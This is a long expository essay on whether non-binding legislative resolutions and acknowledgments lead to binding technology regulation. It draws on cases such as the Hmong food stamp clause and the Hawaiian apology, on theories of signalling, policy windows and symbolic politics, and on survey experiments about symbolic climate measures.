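# Whether symbolic legislative acknowledgments lead to binding technology regulation

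## What non-binding acknowledgments are and what would count as leading to law

A non-binding acknowledgment is a formal statement by a legislature, or by many of its members, that a problem exists or matters. It creates no legal duty. Legislatures have made such statements about climate change, genetic engineering, the treatment of animals, personal privacy and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Binding law followed some of these statements within months but has not followed others. It is an open question whether the statements help bring about binding law. They might make such law easier to pass. They might also give legislators an easy way to look responsive, or simply reflect a public mood that would have produced the law anyway.

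A dispute over food stamps in the United States illustrates most of the difficulty. During the Vietnam War, the United States recruited and armed Hmong people from highland Laos, and it later admitted thousands of them as immigrants. The welfare reform of 1996 cut most legal immigrants off from food stamps, with an exception for noncitizen veterans, but the Hmong did not meet the legal definition of a veteran. In 1997 Congress included a clause in the Balanced Budget Act stating "the sense of the Congress" that Hmong fighters should count as veterans for certain welfare benefits. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees food stamps, read the clause as an opinion that authorised no benefits, and payments stopped on September 1, 1997. Chong Yia Yang, one of the veterans, sued. While his appeal was pending, Congress passed a law on June 23, 1998 that made the Hmong eligible again from that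 November. Yang still sought the fourteen months of missing benefits, but a federal appeals court ruled against him in 1999 in *Yang v. California Department of Social Services*, available from FindLaw. The judges held that the 1997 clause gave him no rights because Congress had "merely intended to plant a seed for future legislation".

A binding law followed the acknowledgment within a year, but the 1998 law did much more than help the Hmong. Vialet (1998), in *Food Stamp Benefits for Legal Immigrants in P.L. 105-185*, estimated that about 250,000 immigrants regained food stamps, including children, refugees and people with disabilities, at a cost of $818 million over five years. President Clinton's budget had contained similar proposals, and Congress had already restored other benefits the year before. However, the law has a separate line for the Hmong that refers to their wartime service,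 and a man of working age like Yang would probably have stayed ineligible without it. The general effort to restore benefits explains why there was a bill, but it does not fully explain why the bill included that line.

### The forms and their legal effect

In the US Congress, one chamber can adopt a simple resolution on its own, and both chambers together can adopt a concurrent resolution. Neither goes to the President for signature, so neither can impose new legal obligations. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can do that only by a vote of both chambers followed by presentation to the President. Congress can also put a sense-of-Congress provision, a statement of opinion like the Hmong clause, in an ordinary bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2019), such provisions have "no force of law" even when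 the bill around them becomes law.

The hardest case for that rule is the joint resolution, which does go to the President and has the full force of law, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. In 1993 Congress used one to apologise for the American part in overthrowing the Hawaiian monarchy a century earlier. The Office of Hawaiian Affairs, a state body that manages land revenue for native Hawaiians, argued that the apology barred the state from selling former crown lands until native claims to them were settled. Hawaii's highest court agreed and stopped the sales, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Hawaii v. Office of Hawaiian Affairs* (2009). In the resolution's main section, Congress had acknowledged, recognised, commended, apologised, expressed a commitment and urged.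 The Court held that all six verbs were "conciliatory or precatory", meaning that they soothed or requested, and that Congress does not create enforceable rights with such words. It also held that the 37 "whereas" clauses at the front, on which the Hawaiian court had relied, had no operative effect, and that Congress would have had to make plain any intention to alter the state's title to its land.

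The Hawaiian apology was formally a statute but bound nobody, so the wording matters more than the type of document. Congress can also combine symbolic and binding wording in one law. *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2009) contrasts the Hawaiian apology with the one Congress gave in 1988 to Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War. The 1988 law included a symbolic expression of regret and also entitled each surviving internee to $20,000.

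Lower courts have read sense-of-Congress provisions in much the same way. The judges in Yang's case relied on *Monahan v. Dorchester Counseling Center* (1992), in which another appeals court refused to enforce a clause stating that each state "should" review its laws on the rights of mental health patients. Such a clause neither requires nor forbids anything, so nobody can violate it. The judges also noted that Congress had directly amended the exception for veterans elsewhere in the same chapter of the Balanced Budget Act, so it knew how to change the rule but had not done so for the Hmong. Courts do use sense-of-Congress provisions for one limited purpose, to help interpret binding provisions that are ambiguous.

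Federal agencies still pay attention to these statements, the Congressional Research Service reports, because Congress may rewrite the statute if an agency ignores one. This happened in the Hmong case, where the department declined to act on the clause and Congress changed the law. *Soft Law* (Gersen and Posner, 2008) applies signalling theory to argue that resolutions in general influence behaviour by informing people about what Congress wants, and hence about future law. In June 2026 the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution directing the President to withdraw American forces from hostilities with Iran. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that such a vote has legal effects without legal force, because the President's claim to use force without authorisation rests partly on Congress having gone along with it in the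 past. That may well be right about war, but it is of little use to a regulator, who cannot fine a company because Congress is known to disapprove.

The weakest form of acknowledgment in Britain is the early day motion, a short text that members of the House of Commons sign to show support. MPs hardly ever debate these motions, according to UK Parliament's *Early Day Motions*. Holden Bates (2026) counted 50,849 of them submitted between 1989 and 2019. The average motion drew 38.7 signatures, and the most common number was one. Strong support was unusual, though a climate motion of 2004–05 drew 416 signatures. In PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now*, the political scientist Philip Cowley found 452 motions with more than 200 signatures over those thirty years and none since 2019. He also warns that MPs sign for many reasons, often trivial ones, so a single motion is little guide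 to what its signatories would vote for.

A motion that the Commons debates and passes carries more weight. David Natzler, then the chief clerk of the House, distinguished orders from resolutions in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). An order directs the House's own officers or procedures, while a resolution expresses a view and "has no immediate effect" unless a statute gives it one. A statute did so in 2017, when MPs resolved to hold an early general election under an Act that prescribed the resolution's wording. "The only way we can change the law is by law," Natzler told the committee. He did allow that a resolution could gain force over time. Under a resolution known as the scrutiny reserve, ministers held back from agreeing to European measures until Parliament had finished examining them. No court could have enforced it, but governments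 of different parties kept to it, and eventually breaking it would have looked like a breach of the constitution.

Governments have varied in how seriously they take other resolutions. *Written evidence from Dr Andrew Defty* reports between five and seven successful opposition motions in each session of the 2010 Parliament, most of them uncontentious. The committee, whose report is summarised in UK Parliament's *Government should respect Commons resolutions, but they do not change the law* (2019), welcomed a promise that departments would respond to resolutions within twelve weeks. It also thought ministers should obey a humble address, a motion by which the House demands government papers. But the committee gave a motion directing ministers to legislate as an example of exceeding the humble address's limits, so even the most powerful motion available to MPs cannot compel a government to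 bring forward a law.

The UK's withdrawal from the European Union illustrates the difference between a parliamentary resolution and a law. After the 2016 referendum, the House of Commons passed a resolution on withdrawal (Parsons, *Triggering article 50*). The UK Supreme Court still held by eight to three in January 2017 that the government needed an Act of Parliament before it could give notice to leave (Fairclough, 2017, *New Judgment*).

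The European Parliament votes on EU laws but generally cannot propose them. That power belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, so a resolution is often the Parliament's only way to start legislation. If a majority of all its members formally request a proposal, the Commission must either make one or give its reasons for refusing. American state legislatures face a similar limit when a problem lies outside their powers. They respond with memorials, which are resolutions that urge another body, usually Congress, to act, but Congress does not have to reply.

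International declarations are a step further from binding domestic law than acknowledgments by a national legislature. A declaration by the United Nations General Assembly does not normally bind the states that vote for it, and a treaty binds only the states that later join it. Moving from declaration to treaty can take decades. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and the two treaties that turned most of it into obligations in 1966, and those treaties took effect only in 1976. National parliaments then still had to give many of the obligations force in domestic law.

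### Binding regulation and regulatory capacity

Whether an acknowledgment led to law depends on what counts as law. Binding regulation means an enforceable legal rule that imposes duties on someone. A more strongly worded second resolution does not meet this standard, and neither does a voluntary code or a government strategy. Some statutes are hard to classify. An Act that orders a ministry to write a report binds the ministry but imposes no new duties on the industry, so it matters who bears the duty as well as whether one exists.

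Regulatory capacity is a separate matter. It consists of the staff, money, expertise, access to information and legal powers that a government needs to make and enforce rules. If a legislature orders the makers of a machine to report every serious accident, the duty has little practical effect when no office receives the reports, the office has only two employees, or it cannot find out about accidents that firms don't report. Outsiders can fairly easily observe five signs of capacity: a named body responsible for the rule, staff, a budget, a power to demand information, and a power to punish. A government may have some of these without the others. For example, it may set up an expert institute with a good budget and no powers, and that institute may later make a binding rule workable. The lack of an agency does not prove that enforcement is weak, since some laws leave enforcement to private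 lawsuits.

The Hmong law shows why it is worth scoring binding force and new capacity separately. The law was binding because officials had to treat the people it described as eligible for food stamps. It created almost no new capacity and needed none, because the food stamp programme already had offices and rules. A legislature that acknowledges a danger from a new technology can seldom rely on an existing programme in this way.

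### Precursor, substitute or by-product

There are three competing hypotheses about how an acknowledgment relates to any later law. The first is that the acknowledgment is a precursor, which makes binding law more likely, earlier or stronger. The second is that it is a substitute, which makes binding law less likely, later or weaker. The third is that it is a by-product of the same pressures that produce the law and has no effect of its own.

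All three readings can be argued from the Hmong record. Representative Cal Dooley called the clause "a first step" and pressed for further legislation, as a sponsor would if it were a precursor. Representative Bruce Vento had tried and failed to get the Hmong a binding exception, and he welcomed the statement of opinion in its place. That looks more like a substitute, and one that hurt the veterans, who went fourteen months without food stamps. Without that compromise, Vento's side might have held out for the exception in 1997 or come away with nothing. The argument for the by-product reading is that the wider campaign to restore benefits to immigrants was under way regardless of the clause.

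A later law does not show which hypothesis is correct, because each is compatible with that order of events. A statement of opinion is quicker and easier to pass than a statute, so it will usually come first even when it contributes nothing. An acknowledgment that substitutes for a law may delay the law rather than prevent it, and the delay would not be visible in the chronology.

Comparing legislatures that adopt an acknowledgment with those that don't can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. In a group of 1,000 legislatures, 400 are under strong public pressure over some technology. Three quarters of these adopt an acknowledgment, and half of both adopters and non-adopters pass a binding law. Of the 600 under little pressure, a tenth adopt an acknowledgment, and a twentieth of both adopters and non-adopters pass a law. In total, 153 of the 360 adopters pass a law (about 43 percent),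 compared with 77 of the 640 non-adopters (12 percent). Adopters are three and a half times as likely to pass a law, even though the acknowledgment has no effect in this example. Only a comparison between legislatures under the same pressure would reveal this, and pressure is hard to measure.

When no law follows a symbolic statement, the reason may be that a law never had the votes, though critics tend to call the statement a substitute for one. To show substitution, one would have to find legislators, campaigners or voters who pressed less for a law because of the statement.

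A single case history will rarely settle whether an acknowledgment led to law, but five questions make it more informative. The first is what the legislators asked for. The early day motion with the most signatures on record, 503, urged India and Pakistan to resolve their differences peacefully, so the lack of a resulting British statute should not count against it. The second is what binding law followed, and how soon. A law that does what the statement requested within a year or two is better evidence of a link than a broader law passed twenty years later, when governments and the technology have changed. The third is what capacity the law created, judged by the five signs, because a precursor that leads only to an unenforceable duty has not achieved much.

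The fourth question is what else could explain the law: a scandal, a court ruling, a change of government, pressure from a trading partner, or an industry that wanted uniform rules. In the Hmong example, the other explanation is the general restoration of food stamps, so the case for a precursor rests on the one line that the restoration does not explain. The fifth question is which similar statements led to no law. People remember the resolutions that seem to have led to a famous law and forget the others, which can be very numerous. Someone who traced a statute back to an early day motion would have picked one text out of more than fifty thousand, and would need to know how many others with as many signatures and as clear a request were not followed by a law.

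## Why a non-binding statement might build regulation or replace it

Political scientists and lawyers have proposed several ways an acknowledgment might help to produce a law or hinder one. These theories give an investigator more to look for than the order of events, because they imply that certain people should behave differently after the statement. Most of this work concerns the United States Congress, and some of it concerns bills or agencies rather than resolutions, so it needs some adapting.

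### Information about future law

Gersen and Posner read resolutions as clues to future law and to what Congress believes about the world. Companies that read them the same way may act before any law exists. Suppose a legislature resolves that the makers of a medical device ought to report accidents. A manufacturer that expects a law to follow has a reason to set up a reporting system now, while the product is still easy to change. A legal duty to report would then cost it little, and it may even want its competitors to bear the same expense. The manufacturer therefore has less reason to oppose a bill, even if no legislator has changed their mind.

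Through the same process, a soft statute (a resolution that influences behaviour without legal force) can make a binding one unnecessary, as Gersen and Posner point out. If every manufacturer starts reporting accidents because it expects to be told to, the legislature may not need to pass a bill. The resolution is then a substitute for the law, though a fairly benign one, since the accidents do get reported. But firms that complied because they expected a law may stop when they no longer expect one, and a firm that never complied will probably need a binding rule.

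How strongly a resolution suggests that a legislature will regulate depends on whether legislatures with no intention of regulating would also pass it. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and the listener cannot check it. A costly signal is one that a sender without the advertised quality would lose too much by copying. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, but a legislature that does not intend to regulate may want to look concerned, and it can adopt the same words as one that does.

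Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 legislatures are serious about regulating some technology, meaning that they would spend time and make enemies to do it. Of these, 90 percent (270) pass a resolution. So do 60 percent (420) of the other 700, because the wording is popular and commits them to nothing. An observer who sees a legislature pass a resolution should then raise the estimated chance that it is serious from 30 percent to 270 out of 690, or 39 percent. The absence of a resolution is more informative, since only 30 of the 310 legislatures without one are serious, which is just under 10 percent.

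Now suppose that the text is politically risky to support, perhaps because it criticises an industry that pays for election campaigns. Serious legislatures still pass it with probability 0.9, but the others pass it with probability 0.2, so only 140 of them adopt it. The chance that an adopter is serious is now 270 out of 410, or 66 percent. A company would therefore be wise to take this resolution more seriously than the first, even though it has no more legal force.

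Supporting a statement shows that legislators are willing to accept political harm only if they foresee that harm. Mayhew's *Congress* (1974), a study of how the wish for re-election shapes what members of Congress do, describes House Republicans who signed an early petition for Barry Goldwater, the party's presidential candidate in 1964. Their share of the vote fell significantly further that year than that of Republicans who had not signed. But the signers seem to have thought the petition would help them, so their signatures did not show that they were willing to lose votes.

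### Attention and policy windows

A different theory, about attention, comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued in 1984 that three largely separate streams run through politics. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes them as the recognition of problems, the development of proposals, and political conditions such as elections, lobbying and the public mood. An issue gets onto the government's agenda when the streams meet in a short policy window, which a crisis may open. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to bring the streams together during that window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as suited to ambiguous situations, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

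An acknowledgment belongs mainly to the problem stream. By passing it, a legislature settles, at least officially, that a condition is a problem and what kind of problem it is, but this does not produce a workable bill or a majority willing to vote for one. On Kingdon's account, an acknowledgment should therefore help most when somebody has already drafted a law and political interest soon follows. If nobody has worked out what to require of whom, attention will probably move to another subject before anyone can, and most policy windows close unused in this way.

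Later researchers separated getting an issue onto the agenda from getting a law adopted. Signé reports that Herweg and colleagues (2015) divided the process into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal passes. Øvald (2024) revised this, arguing that the agenda window produces only "policy commitments", which other politicians must then turn into law by bargaining and building coalitions. Many acknowledgments fit that description. If Øvald is right, a long gap between a statement and a law is normal, and the campaigners who won the statement may not have the allies they need to pass the law.

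An acknowledgment might also weaken what Baumgartner and Jones (1993) called a policy monopoly, in which a stable group controls both how people define an issue and who decides on it. A debate before the whole legislature could take control of a technology away from the one committee or agency that has always dealt with it. But legislators may still focus on a different part of the subject than campaigners do. In a study of social media and Congress cited by Signé, Schiff (2024) found that public attention to the economic side of AI led congressional attention, but public attention to its ethical side did not, even though Congress was showing more interest in ethics.

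A weakness of Kingdon's framework is that it is easy to apply after the event. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some political interest that came together shortly before, and can say that the resolution joined them. Signé reports criticism that the framework is too flexible to test. In response, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) proposed measurable conditions for success. For the problem stream, these are sudden changes in social indicators, evidence that past policies failed, and dramatic events. They do not include a formal statement by the legislature, which fits the by-product reading that a resolution is a sign that legislators have already noticed the problem.

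### Public commitment

Legislators may find it hard to abandon a position they have taken in public. Mayhew thought that the best strategy for most members of Congress at most times was to cling to their past positions and adopt new ones with great caution. A member who has signed a statement that facial recognition threatens civil liberties will have to explain a later vote against a bill to restrict it. Signé describes a tactic that deliberately uses this reluctance, in which advocates advance a proposal in small steps so that decision-makers commit themselves to each part before they can see the size of the whole change. A statement that a problem exists is a natural first step.

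Legislators who back away from an acknowledgment suffer politically only if somebody notices. Mayhew describes interest groups, such as the Anti-Saloon League and the National Rifle Association, that watched every legislator's votes on a single issue and conspicuously rewarded or punished legislators for them. An acknowledgment is easy to forget when no such group follows its subject.

To help build regulation, a statement also has to be specific enough to rule out some later positions. Mayhew notes that during the Vietnam War any competent politician could produce a formula such as "peace with honor at the earliest possible moment", which committed the speaker to nothing. Vague wording attracts more signatures to a resolution, but members who sign it can vote either way on a later bill without contradicting themselves. A demand for a licensing system signed by a few members may therefore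 do more for a future law than a unanimous expression of concern.

### Reassurance

The best-known argument that symbols replace action predates these theories. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, Edelman (1960) asked why groups that stand to gain from the regulation of business so often stop pressing for it. Political scientists had usually blamed apathy. Edelman objected that apathy is a state of mind and can't be observed, so he studied quiescence, meaning that a group makes no demands. He distinguished groups interested in resources, such as goods or the freedom to act, from groups interested in symbols suggesting that a threat is under control. A worried public may be satisfied with the symbol while organised companies keep lobbying over the details that affect their money.

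Econlib's *A must read* (2010) quotes a stronger version from a book by Edelman, which argues that legal symbols reassuring people about economic threats let organised groups claim more "tangible resources" than they otherwise could. Edelman's example was the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, which stressed the duty of public service most emphatically in decisions that let fewer owners control more stations.

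That example concerns a regulator with binding powers, and much of Edelman's evidence came from regulatory statutes that did not deliver what they promised. He did not show that resolutions have the same effect. If Edelman was right, though, a binding law may quiet demands for regulation even more effectively than a resolution because it looks like effective regulation, and a law that imposes an unenforceable duty could quiet them for years.

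Edelman's argument is also hard to apply to acknowledgments because the symbols that interested him suggest that a threat is under control, whereas a legislature that declares an emergency is saying the opposite. Such a statement might alarm people and increase their demands. Edelman recognised in later work that official words can arouse people to militant action as well as reassure them. *Symbolic Policy*, a book whose case studies include government responses to Covid-19, likewise treats symbols as an important part of policymaking, partly because they stir emotions. An acknowledgment seems most likely to reassure people when it comes with a hint that somebody is already dealing with the matter, such as a promised review or a new advisory council. Voter experiments are the best way to find out whether alarm or reassurance is more common.

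A drop in campaigning after a resolution is consistent with Edelman's theory but does not establish it. Edelman acknowledged that a group may also go quiet because it has lost interest or sees no prospect of success.

### Position-taking and message bills

Acknowledgments could replace laws even if they reassured nobody. Mayhew defined position-taking as the public expression of a judgment on anything likely to interest people in politics, and called the member of Congress who does it "a speaker rather than a doer". Voters can see what a member says but can rarely tell how much that member did to pass a law. One House member told an interviewer that audiences at home ignored his sponsorship of a bill but responded to the idea that it might help people, so he began to stress his support for it and stopped mentioning his own role. *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (Highton and Rocca, 2005) quotes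 Mayhew's later remark that politicians "often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects". If so, a legislator who has received credit for a resolution has little electoral reason to do the slow work of passing a law. adambrown.info's *Mayhew*, notes on the whole book, lists delay and symbolism among the expected results.

Position-taking can also draw attention to a new issue. Mayhew suggested that members of Congress in danger of losing their seats try out new issues and others copy the ones that work. Senator Warren Magnuson took up consumer affairs after a surprisingly narrow victory in 1962, and Senator Ernest Hollings made hunger an issue in 1969. Both acted partly out of electoral need, but the issues were real.

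*Virtue Signaling* (Gibbs and Cameron, 2020) presents a formal model of message bills, which legislators introduce knowing they cannot pass. Its main example is the Republican campaign to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. By early 2016, the House had passed repeal legislation 63 times, and it had failed each time.

In the model, a legislator is either a zealot, who shares the voter's dislike of an existing policy, or a slacker, who only wants to stay in office. The voter does not know which type the legislator is. Everyone knows that an opponent with a veto will block any change for now. The legislator decides how many doomed bills to introduce, each of which takes time and effort. The voter may or may not notice the bills before choosing between the legislator and a challenger from the same party. If it becomes possible to change the policy after the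 election, a zealot would do so and a slacker would not.

Doomed bills can convince the voter that a legislator is a zealot because a slacker will give up only so much to be re-elected. Let *b* be the value of holding office, *ζ* the probability that the voter notices the bills, and *k* the value of what a legislator gives up to introduce each bill. A slacker gains at most *ζb* by pretending to be a zealot, and so will not introduce more than *ζb/k* bills. A zealot therefore introduces the smallest whole number of bills that is at least *ζb/k*. If office is worth 10, the voter notices half the time and each bill means giving up 2, then *ζb/k* is 2.5 and the zealot needs three bills. The zealot gives up 6 to introduce them but expects only 5 in benefits from office. The zealot will still introduce them if holding a seat at the next opportunity to change the policy is worth at least 2.

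Gibbs and Cameron conclude that message bills are more likely when voters pay attention, strongly dislike the existing policy and doubt their representative, and when a chance to change the policy may come soon. Message bills are less likely when they take up valuable time or when a real reform would be hard to write. In the basic model, voters benefit because they can keep a zealot and replace a slacker. If half of incumbents and half of challengers are zealots, the chance of having a zealot in office after the election rises from 50 to 75 percent.

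An extension of the model gives a less encouraging result. In it, the legislator can also prepare a workable bill for when reform becomes possible, but each message bill makes that preparation harder. Zealots who send messages then prepare less, so reform is more likely to fail when the opportunity comes, and voters may end up worse off. This result follows from assuming that messages and preparation compete for the same effort, and Gibbs and Cameron did not measure how strongly they compete. They cite the Republicans' failure to replace the Affordable Care Act after regaining control of government, but that failure could have had other causes.

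Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron (2021), in *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling*, tested a version of the model on 1,007 bills introduced in five successive Congresses. They estimated the positions of each bill, the existing policy and the legislators whose agreement was needed to pass the bill. They counted a bill as a message if one of those legislators would have preferred the existing policy, and most of the bills met this test. Members introduced more message bills if they were further from the political centre, and on subjects that mattered to industries in their districts. The results did not support the prediction about policy windows, as minority-party members did not introduce measurably more message bills when their party was likely to win the next majority. Gibbs and colleagues discussed the harm to serious lawmaking but did not test for it. Their method also identifies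 bills that could not pass, whatever the sponsor's intent, so it counts a sponsor who misjudged the votes as sending a message.

Unlike a message bill, a resolution can pass, and it usually takes much less work. The lower effort makes it a weaker signal. If each text in the example above took 0.01 units of effort instead of 2, a zealot would need 500 of them to stand apart from a slacker, so one signature on an early day motion is weak evidence of which type a member is. The lower effort also makes the diversion of effort less worrying, because a member who spends ten minutes on a motion loses little drafting time. The worry is more reasonable for a declaration that takes a committee or a coalition of campaigners a year to negotiate.

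### Why adopters can pass more laws even when the resolution does harm

In the invented example of 1,000 legislatures, 270 serious ones and 420 others passed the easy version of the resolution. Suppose passing it cuts a serious legislature's chance of making binding law from 0.5 to 0.4, perhaps because campaigners relax or members feel they have done their part. Legislatures that are not serious never make binding law.

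| | Legislatures | Serious ones | Laws passed | Share with a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the resolution | 690 | 270 | 108 | 16% |
| Did not pass it | 310 | 30 | 15 | 5% |

Legislatures with a resolution are more than three times as likely to pass a law, even though the resolution made a law less likely wherever one was possible. Without any resolutions, the 300 serious legislatures would be expected to pass 150 laws in total instead of 123. Comparing legislatures with and without a resolution would reveal this harm only if a resolution cut a serious legislature's chance of passing a law from 50 percent to below about 12 percent, the point at which both groups would pass laws at the same rate.

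If the resolution is harder to support, the gap between adopters and non-adopters in how often they pass a law widens. The serious legislatures behave as before, but fewer of the others adopt the resolution, so 26 percent of adopters pass a law, compared with 2.5 percent of non-adopters. A resolution can therefore strongly predict a law while also making one less likely.

In the easy version of this imaginary world, a resolution preceded 108 of the 123 laws, or 88 percent, so a historian who traced the laws backwards might conclude that regulation begins with resolutions. But 582 of the 690 resolutions led to no law. Most of these came from legislatures that were never going to act, and the resolution prevented a law in only about 27 cases, which would look just like the rest. A critic who called all 582 empty substitutes would therefore be wrong about nearly all of them.

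Both would do better to look for signs of seriousness that predate the resolution, such as a drafted bill, money set aside for enforcement, or sponsors who had already taken political risks over the issue. Comparing only serious legislatures would show the true difference, 40 percent against 50, though in practice seriousness comes in degrees.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

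The theories differ most clearly in their predictions of what campaigners and the public will do after the statement. If Edelman is right, people who hear about it will demand less regulation, while industry lobbying continues as before. If the statement works through attention or commitment, campaigners will quote it to legislators and use it to recruit new supporters.

When no law follows, checking whether the original problem has eased helps to distinguish benign substitution from harmful substitution. For Gersen and Posner's mechanism to be at work, companies or agencies must change their behaviour before any bill passes, and change it more after a resolution that was hard to pass than after an easy one. If accidents fall and interest in a law fades, the soft statute may have worked. If interest fades while accidents continue, reassurance or position-taking is a better explanation.

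Kingdon's framework implies that the same statement should have very different results depending on whether a workable proposal already exists, so it helps to find any drafts and their dates. If signing a statement commits members, those who signed a specific text should later vote for the resulting bill more often than colleagues with similar views and districts who did not sign, and the difference should be larger where an interest group tracks their votes. Researchers can look for this difference in roll-call votes, though members who sign usually favoured the cause already. Mayhew's account would gain support if sponsors won as much credit at home for a resolution as for a law and then moved on to other subjects. The diversion argument needs evidence that work on the statement took legislators' and staff time away from drafting.

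If acknowledgments are only by-products, they should not affect whether binding laws pass, how soon they pass or how strong they are. The best test would compare legislatures that adopted a resolution with legislatures where one had enough support to pass but failed by accident, for instance because the session ended before the vote. If both groups went on to pass equally strong binding laws, equally often and equally soon, the statement probably made no difference.

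## Experiments on whether symbolic action raises or lowers demand for law

Survey experiments can test whether hearing about a symbolic step leads people to want less regulation, as Edelman's theory implies, or more. Researchers show a symbolic measure to a randomly chosen group of respondents, then ask everyone about a binding law. Random assignment means that both groups start out under much the same political pressures, which researchers can't arrange when comparing real legislatures. The drawback is that respondents react within minutes to a short text, often about a policy that does not exist.

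The most relevant experiments concern actions similar to symbolic legislative acknowledgments, such as government gestures, mild policies that place almost no burden on people, and voluntary promises by companies. These actions raised support for binding rules in some experiments and lowered it in others.

### Symbols attached to a costly law

The best evidence that a symbol can help comes from France, where the government abandoned a planned rise in the carbon tax after it set off the Yellow Vests protests of 2018. In *More than Symbols*, Tallent, Jan and Sattelmayer (2026) define a symbolic policy as one that sends the public a meaningful message but has little material effect. Their main example is a rule requiring ministers to travel within France by train instead of plane. The rule would barely reduce emissions, but it is not strictly an acknowledgment because ministers would have to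 change their behaviour.

In the first survey, 2,010 people read fictitious government announcements in the winter of 2023–24. One announcement lowered the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour, and another banned domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in under five hours. Some respondents saw the measure alone, and others saw it with either the train rule for ministers or a restriction on private jets. All respondents rated their agreement with the announcement on a four-point scale.

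Adding the train rule raised agreement with the speed limit announcement by 19.8 percent of the scale's range, or about 0.6 of a point. Adding the restriction on private jets raised it by 16.5 percent. The same additions raised agreement with the flight ban by only 7 and 3.5 percent. Tallent and colleagues think the difference arose because people found the speed limit more of a burden. Nearly half of the respondents travelled mainly by car, while only about 35 percent had flown in the previous year. The effects did not depend on whether respondents were left-wing or right-wing, or on whether they relied on a car.

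To find out why the symbols worked, the researchers also held 53 interviews with 63 people in Alsace, Lorraine and Brittany. Many interviewees objected less to the cost of climate policy than to some people escaping it. A small-town mayor who favoured climate action said that flights by the rich had to be addressed even if they made up only half a percent of emissions. Two young people in Lorraine complained of politicians who flew to Brittany for a school visit and then lectured everyone else about restraint. Others doubted that the government was serious while the heaviest polluters carried on, or said that politicians never listened to them. Tallent and colleagues drew their main explanations from these interviews, which are that a symbolic measure can make a costly law look fairer, improve people's opinion of how politicians behave, and make the government's commitment more believable.

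A second survey, of 3,300 people a year later, tested these explanations and paired a carbon tax with a new symbolic measure, a yearly parliamentary discussion of an environmental proposal from citizens. This discussion is the closest measure in the French surveys to an acknowledgment, since parliament would not have to adopt the proposal. This time, some respondents saw only the symbolic measure, and some read that the government had explicitly ruled out one of the two measures. The table shows the change in agreement, as a percentage of the scale's range, compared with people who saw only the costly measure.

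| Content of the announcement | Speed limit and ministers' trains | Carbon tax and yearly discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures | +16.5 | +10.1 |
| Symbolic measure only | +41.3 | +44.7 |
| Symbolic measure, with the costly one ruled out | positive, but below +41.3 | +38.6 |
| Costly measure, with the symbolic one ruled out | −7.9 | slightly positive |

Telling people that the symbolic gesture was missing had opposite effects in the two cases. People who read that drivers would have to slow down while ministers kept flying liked the announcement less than people who read nothing about ministers. But people who read that there would be no yearly parliamentary discussion liked the carbon tax slightly more, contrary to what the researchers expected. One possible reason is that letting ministers keep flying reveals a double standard, while skipping a discussion that people were never promised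 does not, so few would feel insulted by it.

A larger problem is that respondents rated the whole announcement, not the speed limit or the tax within it. Adding something popular to something unpopular will usually raise the rating of the package, even if nobody's opinion of the unpopular part improves. If respondents had averaged their opinions of the two parts, the speed limit package would have scored about 21 points above the speed limit alone, and the carbon tax package about 22 points above the tax alone. The actual gains were smaller. Tallent and colleagues argue that the symbol changes what the unpopular policy means to people, and respondents who saw both measures did find the announcement fairer and the government more serious. But those answers also concerned the whole announcement, so they do not establish whether anyone viewed the tax itself more favorably.

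This matters little if a government intends to pass both measures together, but a good deal if the law is supposed to follow the symbolic measure, because voters will then judge the law separately.

The survey also contains evidence for substitution. An announcement that promised the yearly discussion and explicitly ruled out the tax scored 28.5 points higher than one that promised both. A government that wanted only to please the public would hold the discussion and drop the tax, though saying it had ruled out the tax would lower its score by about six points compared with not mentioning it. Respondents also judged the symbolic measures more effective at cutting emissions than the costly ones. Tallent and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them. They warn that a government that adopted only symbolic measures could eventually deepen the cynicism that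 makes climate policy unpopular.

### Mild measures offered alongside a tax

The same misjudgement appeared in six experiments that asked people about a strong policy and a weak one. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The weak one would give households renewable electricity by default. This is a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding anything or raising prices. Some respondents could choose only between the tax and doing nothing, while the rest could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

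In the first experiment, with 201 people, offering the nudge cut support for the tax from 70 to 55 percent, even though people could choose both. A repeat with 800 people produced smaller drops, from 72 to 63 percent and, when the description stressed higher heating and transport bills, from 46 to 38 percent. Neither was statistically significant by the usual standard. The result was clearer in a further experiment with 802 people, where the green nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent, while a nudge to save for retirement left it at 44 percent. People therefore wanted the tax less because another policy seemed to address the same problem, not just because they were reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

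The order of the decisions also affected support for the tax. When respondents decided on the tax first, 61 percent supported it, but only 43 percent did so after deciding on the nudge. Support fell similarly, from 76 to 59 percent, among graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. If acknowledgments work similarly, starting with a statement could reduce support for a later law.

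In the last experiment, 70 percent of people who considered the tax first supported it, compared with 60 percent of those who considered the nudge first. A third group also considered the nudge first but was told that its total effect would be small and that most carbon emissions came from other sources. In that group, 72 percent supported the tax, and about four in five still supported the nudge. Pointing out that revenue from the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes raised support for it about as much. It seems that many people had stopped supporting the tax because they overestimated the nudge, and a short correction was enough to restore their support.

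### Voluntary action by companies

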